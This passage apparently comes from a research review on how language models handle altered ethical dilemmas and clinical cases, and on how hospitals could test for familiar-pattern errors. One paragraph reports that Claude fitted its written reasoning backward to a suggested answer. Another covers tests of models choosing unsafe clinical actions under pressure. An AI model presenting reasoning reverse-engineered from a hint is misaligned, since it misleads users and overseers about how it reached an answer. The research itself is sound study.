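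In ethical cases, researchers can compare a model's argument with the action it recommends. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classical dilemmas, including the trolley problem, the Heinz dilemma and a doctor's decision whether to tell the truth. Other language models rated each argument using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Stages 1 and 2 concern punishment and self-interest, stages 3 and 4 concern social expectations and rules, and stages 5 and 6 concern abstract principles.

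The raters put 86% of the responses in stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of people's reasoning falls in those stages, and about half in stage 4. Some models also gave stage 5 or 6 arguments for actions that the researchers associated with stages 3 and 4, which they call "moral decoupling". It was most pronounced in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least pronounced in the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

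For most models, arguments and actions broadly matched. The overall association between them was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatches are hard to interpret because the analysis treats breaking a rule as the principled choice. An answer might cite a patient's dignity as the reason the doctor should follow the rule and tell the truth. That combines a high-stage argument with a rule-following action, but the two are consistent. Kohlberg's method scored the reasons people gave, and someone at any stage could argue for or against breaking the law.

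The stages suit models poorly for other reasons too. Kohlberg designed them to describe how people's moral thinking develops as they grow up, and a language model has no comparable childhood. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, which often means talking about rights, fairness and dignity. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, since the scoring rewards the same language as the training. No human raters checked the scores, and the model raters may also have given that language higher scores.

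The study describes the models' consistency across dilemmas as "near-robotic" because their arguments were rated at similar stages each time. Their choices varied much more. Almost all responses favored breaking the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and almost all favored following it in the doctor dilemma. The models therefore responded to differences between the cases, even though they used similar moral language throughout.

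When a model's argument doesn't match its action, its response lacks coherence, which is separate from faithfulness. If a model recited the usual argument and the usual conclusion about a transfusion, its response would be coherent even if the parents in the case had consented.

### Tracing a diagnosis inside the model

Direct evidence of how a model reached an answer must come from its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with parts that are easier to interpret, and used it to find features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts such as "pregnancy". They then graphed how the features influenced one another and the answer, and tested the graph by suppressing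 features in the original model.

One prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asks which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered "visual disturbances", a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

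The word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, but features for the condition were active before Claude named a symptom. The pregnancy features did the most to activate them, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features then activated features for the condition's other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, another possible diagnosis, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

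In the graph, the words in the prompt influenced the answer "visual disturbances" through a diagnosis, and suppressing that diagnosis changed the answer. This is good evidence that Claude used an intermediate step it hadn't written down. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that if Claude had merely repeated medical text, the graph should have run straight from the prompt to the answer.

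A model that goes from symptoms to preeclampsia to further symptoms may be following a familiar pattern, because the patient is a textbook case and medical texts repeat that route many times. The same model could still diagnose preeclampsia in an altered case where a decisive finding pointed to another diagnosis.

Other graphs were harder to interpret. When told about a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude sensibly asked about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from his symptoms, but features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, received very little. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions.

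The same study found a case in which Claude fitted its written reasoning to a suggested answer. The researchers asked Claude for five times the cosine of a large number and suggested that the result was 4. Claude worked backward from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The internal evidence confirms this kind of backward reasoning, which researchers can only infer from the model's answers in the hint experiments.

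Tracing has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successful ones. The replacement model is imperfect, and the graphs don't show why the model attends to one part of a prompt over another. This is a major gap for altered cases, where the main question may be why a sentence about consent had so little effect. Anthropic also reports that tracing takes hours of work even for short prompts, so a clinic couldn't use it in this form to check every answer.

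### Recalled and computed answers

Recall and reasoning can contribute to the same answer. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. There may therefore be no single answer to which one the model "really" used, and it is more useful to ask which one determines the output when they lead to different answers.

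More recent work looks for a general signal that would separate reasoning from recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses evidence that a single direction in a model's internal activity can distinguish questions that call for reasoning from those that call for a remembered fact. But this classifies the question rather than how the model answered it. The usual transfusion dilemma and the altered one both call for reasoning, so the signal could be the same for both even if the model recited its answer to each.

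Researchers could test the familiar-pattern explanation by comparing a model's internal activity on a standard case and on its altered version. In the case of the young smoker, they could look for features representing a collapsed lung and a pulmonary embolism, and check whether the history of a clot activates the second. If it doesn't, the history has had little effect on the diagnosis. If it does but the model still diagnoses a collapsed lung, the history was represented but given too little weight. The written explanation could be identical either way.

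## Do reasoning models and better prompts remove the effect?

A model that gives too little weight to a decisive fact might do better if it worked through the case before answering, as reasoning models are designed to do. OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. A month later, several of the researchers behind the cipher experiments published a test of it.

### Better at rare tasks, still better at likely answers

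McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1 some of the puzzles that earlier models had done poorly on. Its largest gains were on rare versions of common tasks. Earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, and its scores on the common and rare versions of the other four tasks were also similar.

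o1's accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. When it decoded ciphers, it was right 92% of the time on the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of the time on those with the least likely ones, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. o1 was far more accurate on both kinds of message, but the gap between them hadn't narrowed. Its accuracy also depended on the answer's probability in the three other tasks that tested this, such as reversing a list of words.

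Near-perfect scores can hide a frequency effect because they leave little room for a model to do better on the common version of a task. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the message was unlikely, o1 also decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 more accurately than one with a shift of 12.

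They used the length of o1's reasoning as a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users but reported how many tokens it contained. o1 used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for the rare cipher and for second-letter acronyms than for the common versions of those tasks, even though its accuracy was almost the same. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were about equal.

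An unusual problem warrants more work, so a longer chain of thought isn't a fault. The token counts show only that some rare tasks remained harder for o1. In an altered dilemma, a chain as short as the one for the standard case might be more worrying, because the model may not have detected the change.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why o1 remained sensitive to probability. It presumably still generates its reasoning by predicting text, so each step may be biased toward likely wording. If it also compares several chains of thought, it may select one because the answer sounds plausible. The second possibility is a particular concern in medicine, where the familiar diagnosis nearly always sounds plausible. One remedy they propose is to give part of the work to a component that makes no probabilistic judgments, such as a program that runs Python code. That would work for a cipher,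 but code can't easily determine whether a sentence about consent settles a dilemma.

### Why reasoning helped on one medical test and not on others

The medical tests from 2025 give a mixed picture:

| Test | Measure | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with the right option replaced | Points lost | DeepSeek-R1: 9; o3-mini: 16 | 26 to 38 |
| mARC-QA | Accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: 52%; o1: 48% | DeepSeek-V3: 50%; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 50% |
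| *MedEinst* | Bias trap rate | DeepSeek-R1: 46%; QwQ-32B: 45%; GPT-5: 52% | Kimi K2: 47% |

Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct options, and Chen and colleagues, who created *MedEinst*, prompted every model for a chain of thought. The first and last rows therefore compare models trained to reason with models that were only prompted to reason step by step.

The results probably differ because only *MedEinst* keeps the familiar answer available. On the altered exam questions, that answer is gone, and a model can use a long chain of thought to reject the remaining options one by one. In *MedEinst*, the familiar diagnosis fits nearly everything in the case, so a model can check it against the symptoms at length, find that most match, and stop. More reasoning helps there only if the model gives the changed finding enough weight.

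The answer key may also explain part of the difference, since some of the original diagnoses in *MedEinst* remain defensible after the change.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the physicians' average on mARC-QA in the later evaluation by Merenda and colleagues, but it had one of the highest trap rates on *MedEinst*. A good result on one kind of altered case is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

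### Switching the reasoning on and off

Models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, instead ran the same five models with their reasoning setting on and off. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode, giving a yes-or-no verdict and naming the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarian or deontological (judging by duties and rules). Madur then compared the majority answers from the two modes.

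| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, reasoning changed the stated framework more often than the verdict. Reasoning may often give a new justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. But some of these changes are random. Within one mode, the three runs gave different verdicts in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and different frameworks in 4 to 22. Taking the majority of three answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

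The amount of reasoning also varied widely. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, while Qwen wrote 80 times as much. Claude's stable verdicts are therefore little evidence of what long deliberation would do. Gemini's "off" setting was only its lowest one, so that test compared a little reasoning with somewhat more.

A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, because the scenarios have no agreed right answers. Madur, an independent researcher, wrote them alone, without a panel of ethicists to check them. If a model reverses its verdict on pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, the new answer may include a consideration the first one missed, or it may repeat a different textbook argument.

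Agreement between models has the same limitation. In the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of model pairs giving the same verdict rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. Madur acknowledges that the statistical support for this is weak, and models can also agree because they converge on the same published answer. Reasoning also produced a dissenting verdict in four of the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous.

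Another part of the study used a test that comes closer to having a right answer. Madur wrote ten dilemmas in three versions each, changing a characteristic such as race or nationality. With reasoning on, the number of dilemmas with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. The drops are encouraging where the characteristic is irrelevant, but some that Madur varied, such as age or criminal history, can matter morally.

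Many of the scenarios are famous, and Madur accepts that models may have memorized the usual verdicts. Testing the altered transfusion case with reasoning on and off would be more informative, because the familiar answer to it is wrong.

### Easy questions and the models of late 2026

Fascendini and colleagues found that early-2026 models such as GPT-5.4 could still fall back on familiar answers when given altered riddles, but those models answered without extended reasoning. A newer Google study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), tested 18 models, most of them released after July. Its 544 questions are easy for people, but each had been answered incorrectly by at least one earlier model. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

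The questions form 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group test the same skill with different names, wording or images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

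Arithmetic partly explains the lower figure. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The leading models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs.

People might not do better under the same rule. Individual volunteers solved 91% of the original questions in these groups, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked the volunteers to answer repeatedly. The 86% shows that the models can improve, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

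Only a small part of the test concerns familiar answers. In about 8% of the wrong answers, or less than 1% of all answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail. This kind of error must be more common on questions that have a famous version, since many of the questions, including the one about mugs, have none. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in the study, classified the errors. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, but human reviewers only spot-checked the labels.

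Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting whole groups right from 63% to 80%. Its score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well with a little reasoning and with a lot. Extra reasoning seems to help most when a task has steps a model can carry out and check in writing. An altered dilemma may have few such steps, because there is little left to work out once the model takes into account that the parents have agreed.

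### Warning the model

The easiest remedy to try is a prompt warning the model that a familiar-looking case may contain an unusual detail. Nobody appears to have published a test of this warning on altered ethical or clinical cases, so the evidence comes from tests of related prompts.

The closest medical example is a 2025 study announced in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Researchers gave six models 300 cases, each containing an invented disease, lab value or clinical sign. Without a safeguard, the models elaborated on the invented detail in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). A researcher quoted by HIT Consultant (2025) said a safety reminder cut these errors "nearly in half".

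That is a large effect, but the reminder encouraged the models to doubt what the case said. In an altered case, the unusual detail is true, and the model has to accept it. A model that expects false details might dismiss the parents' consent as a mistake and answer the familiar dilemma instead.

Telling models to trust the wording has its own cost. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, that instruction generally lowered scores on the original problems. Even a small loss of this kind can outweigh a large gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning raises accuracy on altered cases from 60% to 80% and lowers it on standard cases from 95% to 93%. If *p* is the share of cases that are altered, the warning improves overall accuracy only when:

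20*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/11

The warning would look very effective in a benchmark where half of the cases are altered, but in a clinic where one case in a hundred has such a twist, it would cause more errors than it prevented. Those it prevented might be more serious, though.

A general instruction to be careful may not help much either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday questions about cause and effect in which changing one word reverses the answer. People and models made similar mistakes. People who got a question wrong the first time were considerably more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again later than people who had first answered it correctly, so inattention and guessing can't fully explain their errors. The models' mistakes were also very consistent across models.

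### Asking for the decisive facts first

A more specific prompt would ask the model to list the facts that could change the answer before it gives one. In *MedEinst*, GPT-5's written reasoning left out the decisive finding in about 35% of its errors. If listing the facts corrected all of those errors and no others, the trap rate would fall from 52% to about 34%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because GPT-5 might list the finding and still disregard it.

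This prompt should do less harm on standard cases than a warning, since it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. It could still lead a model to give a minor detail too much weight. Measuring that would require standard cases with unusual but irrelevant facts, where the familiar answer is still correct.

### Safety reminders from Mount Sinai

A larger study from Mount Sinai, publicized in October 2026, tested short safety reminders on 20 models. The share of harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved (Nordqvist, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, 2026). The abstract of an earlier version, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, reports just over 10 million test scenarios, so chance can't explain the overall drop.

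Each case in the supplement to Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* includes a request to do something unsafe, such as starting a procedure without formal consent to keep a surgical list on time. The model chooses between two harmful and two safe options. Many versions add pressure, such as an order from a senior doctor. The reminders stress hospital policy, the risk to the patient, or the need to verify details such as identity and consent.

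These are not familiar-pattern errors, because the textbook answer, refusing to operate without consent, is correct here. A reminder that pushes a model toward textbook answers should therefore help in this study, but its effect on an altered case is hard to predict. In the transfusion case, a prompt to verify consent might make the model notice that the parents have consented, while a prompt to escalate might make it refer a settled case to the hospital's lawyers.

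Every case has a safe option that counts as correct, so the study can't measure how often the reminders would block a reasonable request. However, the reminders may take up more of colleagues' time by increasing escalation. In cases the researchers wrote themselves, without added pressure, harmful choices fell from 9.7% to 6.6%, while the share of answers choosing the last option, usually escalation, rose from 28.8% to 42.4%. Much of that increase came from answers moving away from the other safe option, which was to decline the request or follow the proper procedure.

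### An agent that checks the evidence

Chen and colleagues tried a more elaborate remedy called ECR-Agent. An agent is a program that takes a model through several steps and lets it use tools such as a search engine. ECR-Agent first prompts the model for five possible diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's findings and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches the medical literature for findings that would distinguish the candidates, and checks which findings each diagnosis should have produced. A diagnosis gains points for matching findings and loses points for conflicting or missing ones. The model makes its final choice using this evidence, its first impression and similar cases stored in the agent's memory.

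The researchers built the agent on Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, and tested it with and without the memory. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| System | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Bias trap rate | Switched correctly | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.25% | 11.86% | 43.46% | 29% | 27% |
| With evidence checks | 55.49% | 19.94% | 38.32% | 36% | 26% |
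| With evidence checks and memory | 69.49% | 24.21% | 33.75% | 35% | 31% |

Robust accuracy doubled, mostly because the agent diagnosed many more standard cases correctly. If it had still switched to the new diagnosis at the original rate of 29%, its robust accuracy would have reached about 20%, so only around 4 of the 12 points gained came from handling the changed finding better. Even with every component, the agent failed to give the new diagnosis in about two-thirds of the pairs whose standard case it had solved.

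The agent's trap rate was lower, but the share of all pairs in which the system solved the standard case and then kept the old diagnosis rose from 17.5% to 23.5%. This rise doesn't mean that the agent reads altered cases less well, because a pair can count as a trap error only if the system solves the standard case, and the agent missed far fewer standard cases.

The agent also improved accuracy on standard cases by 29 points. It requires extra computation, literature searches and a supply of labeled cases. Two other agents built on the same model were less successful. MDAgents, in which copies of a model take different roles and debate, lowered the trap rate slightly, to 40%, but reduced baseline accuracy from 40% to 30%. DyLAN, which selects the agents that seem to contribute most, had similar results.

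The reason for a correct switch can also be bad. In the case of the young smoker, ECR-Agent changed the diagnosis from a collapsed lung to a pulmonary embolism, which matched the answer key. In its explanation, it treated the earlier blood clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, but a person who has had a clot can still have a collapsed lung.

### Does training on altered cases teach the test?

The agent's memory came from 853 labeled cases covering the same 49 diseases as the test. When the agent misdiagnosed a case, GPT-5 gave it feedback for up to three rounds, and the system stored the reasoning that led to the right diagnosis. The test cases were separate, but both sets came from DDXPlus and follow the same disease profiles.

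The table suggests that the memory mainly taught the agent about those diseases. Adding it raised baseline accuracy by 14 points, while the share of correct switches stayed about the same. The trap rate fell, but the agent more often gave a third answer that was neither the trap nor the correct one. The evidence checks improved results without the memory, so they are the more promising part of the system for diseases outside the test.

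Training a model directly on altered cases carries a similar risk. If the changed sentence always reverses the answer in the training pairs, the model could learn to reject the obvious diagnosis whenever something looks out of place. It would then do well on similar pairs but badly on ordinary patients, who often have a finding that doesn't quite fit. Tam and colleagues saw a comparable trade-off when they trained a small model on questions with "None of the above".

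Training can also teach something more general, as it did in the study of logic puzzles. To find out which has happened, researchers would need to test the trained model on diseases and kinds of change that it hadn't practiced. They should also include edits that look important but don't change the diagnosis, because a model that has only learned to distrust the familiar answer will fail those. Keeping the questions private also helps, and Kelly and colleagues have withheld 432 of their 544.

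## What tests would show whether the effect limits clinical use?

A model's error rate on altered cases doesn't measure how often it would give patients wrong advice, because researchers write those cases to provoke errors and decide how many to include. In a clinic, the share of patients with an unusual fact that determines the right advice depends on who needs treatment, and a doctor may catch the model's mistake before it affects anyone. Doctors working without a model also make mistakes with such patients, so the risk from a model has to be compared with theirs.

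### From a failed test to an uncaught error

Take 1,000 cases, with invented numbers throughout. In 5% of them, a decisive unusual fact makes the familiar answer wrong. The model gives the familiar answer anyway in 30% of those, and clinicians who review its answers catch 60% of the errors:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = 6

The model makes 15 errors, and the clinicians fail to catch six of them. Without the model, the clinicians miss the unusual fact and make an error in 10 of the same 50 cases. In this example, using the model reduces the errors from 10 to six, even though the model gets nearly a third of the unusual cases wrong.

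Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on each:

| Change | Errors with the model | Errors by clinicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 |
| Clinicians catch 30% of the model's errors | 10.5 | 10 |
| Model gives the familiar answer in 52% of unusual cases | 10.4 | 10 |
| Clinicians alone miss 10% of unusual cases | 6 | 5 |
| 10% of cases have a decisive unusual fact | 12 | 20 |

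The 52% is GPT-5's bias trap rate in *MedEinst*. Doubling the share of unusual cases doubles both totals, so it raises the stakes but doesn't change which arrangement is better. That depends on the other three inputs. If *f* is the model's error rate on unusual cases, *c* the share of its errors that clinicians catch, and *m* the clinicians' own error rate on those cases, the model helps when:

*f* × (1 − *c*) < *m*

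With the starting numbers, the model can fail up to 50% of unusual cases before it does more harm than good. If nobody reviews its answers, the limit falls to 20%.

This calculation leaves out some important effects. The model was right in 35 of the 50 unusual cases, and clinicians may reject some of those answers. If they wrongly rejected a tenth of them, that would add 3.5 errors, nearly cancelling the four the model prevented. The model also affects the 950 ordinary cases, where a change of one percentage point in the error rate means 9.5 errors, more than twice the number prevented. The calculation also ignores severity, counting a missed embolism and an unnecessary cream as one error each.

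A hospital could estimate *f* and *m* by giving the model and its own clinicians the same altered cases. Existing results are a rough guide at best, because *MedEinst* and mARC-QA use cases that researchers selected or wrote to be difficult. To find the share of patients with a decisive unusual fact, someone has to read ordinary records and count those patients, because a constructed test can't show how common they are.

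### How often do clinicians catch a model's errors?

The catch rate is the hardest input to estimate. It may be lower than the clinicians' success rate without the model, because a plausible diagnosis can stop a doctor from looking for another one. The model's explanation won't always help, since it may leave out the decisive finding. Reviewers may also lose concentration when errors are rare, and in the example the model makes a familiar-pattern error in one of 67 cases.

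Companies sometimes report how often clinicians agree with their systems, but this doesn't reveal the catch rate. Nolla Health, which offers AI-issued acne prescriptions in Utah, reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Two very different systems could have an agreement rate of 96%:

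| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations | 4 | 10 |
| Errors that clinicians catch | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 40% |

The table assumes that clinicians never reject a correct recommendation. If they do, a 96% agreement rate could even mean that they caught nothing.

To measure the catch rate, the share of a model's errors that clinicians notice, researchers need to know in advance which recommendations are wrong. They could give clinicians simulated patients with a model's recommendations, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones the clinicians reject. With 100 independent errors and a true catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Most of the recommendations should be correct, as they would be in practice, or the clinicians will learn to distrust all of them.

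### What realistic studies show

Some studies from 2026 are closer to clinical work than exam questions are. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, dated from late 2025. The models had to select all the conditions worth considering (the differential diagnosis), then choose tests, a final diagnosis and treatment as they received more information about each case.

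Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the research, announced in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had the full information. However, their failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because only fully correct answers counted. A model failed if it missed one of five plausible conditions or added one that didn't belong. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20).

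The weakness is much smaller on the study's accuracy measure, which seems to give partial credit. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and in a statistical model of individual questions, accuracy on the differential diagnosis was 8 points lower than in the comparison category.

Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on one answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. If so, this could contribute to familiar-pattern errors, since a model that never considers a pulmonary embolism may overlook evidence for one. But the failure rate doesn't distinguish models that omitted a condition from models that listed too many conditions. The researchers switched off optional reasoning settings, used public cases that the models might have seen in training, and did not test clinicians.

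Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts, has been compared with physicians. Researchers published its results in *Science* in October 2026. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. One program supplies the requested information from the full case record, and another scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

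| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the physicians could use textbooks and online references on the hard cases, and scored 22% without them. They were general physicians working alone, so the results don't show how the system compares with a team of specialists. The cases were also simulated. When the system ordered a test that the real doctors hadn't run, the simulation program invented a realistic result, which may have been more typical than the patient's real one would have been.

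Neither study separates cases with a decisive unusual fact from the rest. The result on the very hard cases is some evidence that AI systems can get past a common diagnosis, because a system that always chose the most common disease would do badly on those cases. But AI systems may search more carefully when a case is strange throughout than when it looks ordinary except for one decisive detail.

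The 80% score on typical emergency cases could also hide a serious weakness. If 5% of those cases had a decisive unusual fact, a system could fail all of them and still score 80% overall by getting 84% of the others right.

Another *Science* study, published in April 2026, used real emergency patients. Researchers graded an OpenAI reasoning model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or close to correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

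According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Medical Brief, the researchers chose the emergency patients at random. In a random sample, unusual facts appear about as often as they do in that hospital. If reviewers marked the patients whose cases included such facts, researchers could use the same records to measure both the share of unusual cases and the model's accuracy on them.

### Four tests before clinical use

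A hospital could run four tests, from the cheapest to the most realistic, to find out whether familiar-pattern errors should limit a model's use. The thresholds below are derived from the invented numbers in the first calculation, so a real hospital would need to set its own and make them stricter for more dangerous errors.

| Test | Outcome | Sample | Bar | Restrict | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
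| Paired standard and altered cases | Model's error rate on altered cases | 300 pairs | Over 50% | 20% to 50% | Under 20% |
| Clinicians on the same cases | Model's error rate divided by clinicians' | The same 300 pairs | Over 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 | Under 1 |
| Silent running on live cases | The same ratio, for cases with a decisive unusual fact | 6,000 cases | Over 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 | Under 1 |
| Trial with and without the model | Uncaught errors | About 7,800 cases per group | More with the model | No clear difference | Clearly fewer with the model |

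A "restrict" result means a clinician should approve every answer, or the hospital should exclude the conditions on which the model fails. In the first three tests, a "permit" result only allows the hospital to move to the next test.

For the paired cases, the hospital should start from records of its own patients. Clinicians would change one decisive fact in each record. Other clinicians would then diagnose both versions without knowing the intended answers, which would expose mistakes in the answer key. Adding matched unfamiliar stories would show how much of the error rate comes from familiarity. That would help the hospital choose a remedy, but the decision about use depends on the total error rate. The model also has to do well on the standard cases, because otherwise it could pass by rejecting every obvious diagnosis.

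A model that passes every test case may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no failures in 300 altered cases could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without a failure, and these must be different cases rather than rewordings of the same few.

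Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how many people use the model. If 5% of patients have a decisive unusual fact and the model fails on 1% of those patients, it makes one such error per 2,000 patients overall. A service that handled a million cases a year could make 500 of these errors before any review.

The second test measures the clinicians' error rate instead of assuming it is 20%. If the clinicians fail 20% of the 300 altered cases and the model fails 30%, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 7 points, so the hospital could detect the 10-point gap.

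Whether a model seems good enough for clinical use can depend on which clinicians it is compared with. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that models matched or surpassed a mid-career physician's overall score on a prenatal diagnosis exam. But on questions that required interpreting a patient's case, the best model was up to 25 points less accurate than the chief physician. The fairest comparison is with the people who would otherwise treat the patients.

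A hospital could test the model by silent running, in which the model receives live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. This would show whether the model can find a decisive fact in long, disorganized notes. If 5% of cases contain such a fact, the hospital needs about 6,000 cases to get 300 that do. Reviewers should identify those facts without seeing the model's answers. If they examine only the cases where the model and the doctor disagreed, they will miss those where both gave the same wrong familiar answer.

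Microsoft plans a related study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the study will test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms. The study will provide more realistic evidence than the simulations, but it will reveal familiar-pattern errors only if the researchers report unusual cases separately.

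Only the final test measures what happens when clinicians use the model. A hospital would randomly assign cases to clinicians with or without it and count the errors that nobody caught. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 errors per 1,000 cases to six, the trial would need about 7,800 cases in each group, and more if individual clinicians differ widely. A trial with only unusual cases would need about 330 per group because errors would be more common, falling from 20% to 12%. But clinicians who saw only unusual cases would soon expect them. Mixing simulated unusual cases with ordinary ones would reduce this problem.

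The trial would provide evidence only about using the model with clinicians. Testing unsupervised use would require a separate group in which no clinician reviewed the model's answers, initially with simulated patients.

### Testing ethical advice without testing values

Tests of ethical advice should use dilemmas that a stated fact has already settled, such as the altered transfusion case, so that evaluators don't mark an answer wrong merely because they disagree with it. To check that the fact settles the dilemma, researchers could recruit ethicists who disagree sharply about the standard version, for example about how readily courts should overrule religious parents. If these ethicists agree that the parents' consent resolves the altered case, it can go into the test. Otherwise, it belongs with the open dilemmas.

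Evaluators should then score how the model handles the facts, separately from its conclusion. For the transfusion case, they would record whether the reply recognized the consent, ignored it, or described the parents as refusing. As another check, evaluators with opposing moral views could score the same replies. If their scores differ systematically, the test still measures agreement with someone's values.

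Researchers should report the model's answers to open dilemmas separately, as a description of its tendencies. In the audit by Chandak and colleagues, for example, four models gave much less weight to patient autonomy than physicians did. A hospital could reasonably reject a model for that reason, but the decision would be a choice about values and wouldn't show that the model had misread the cases.

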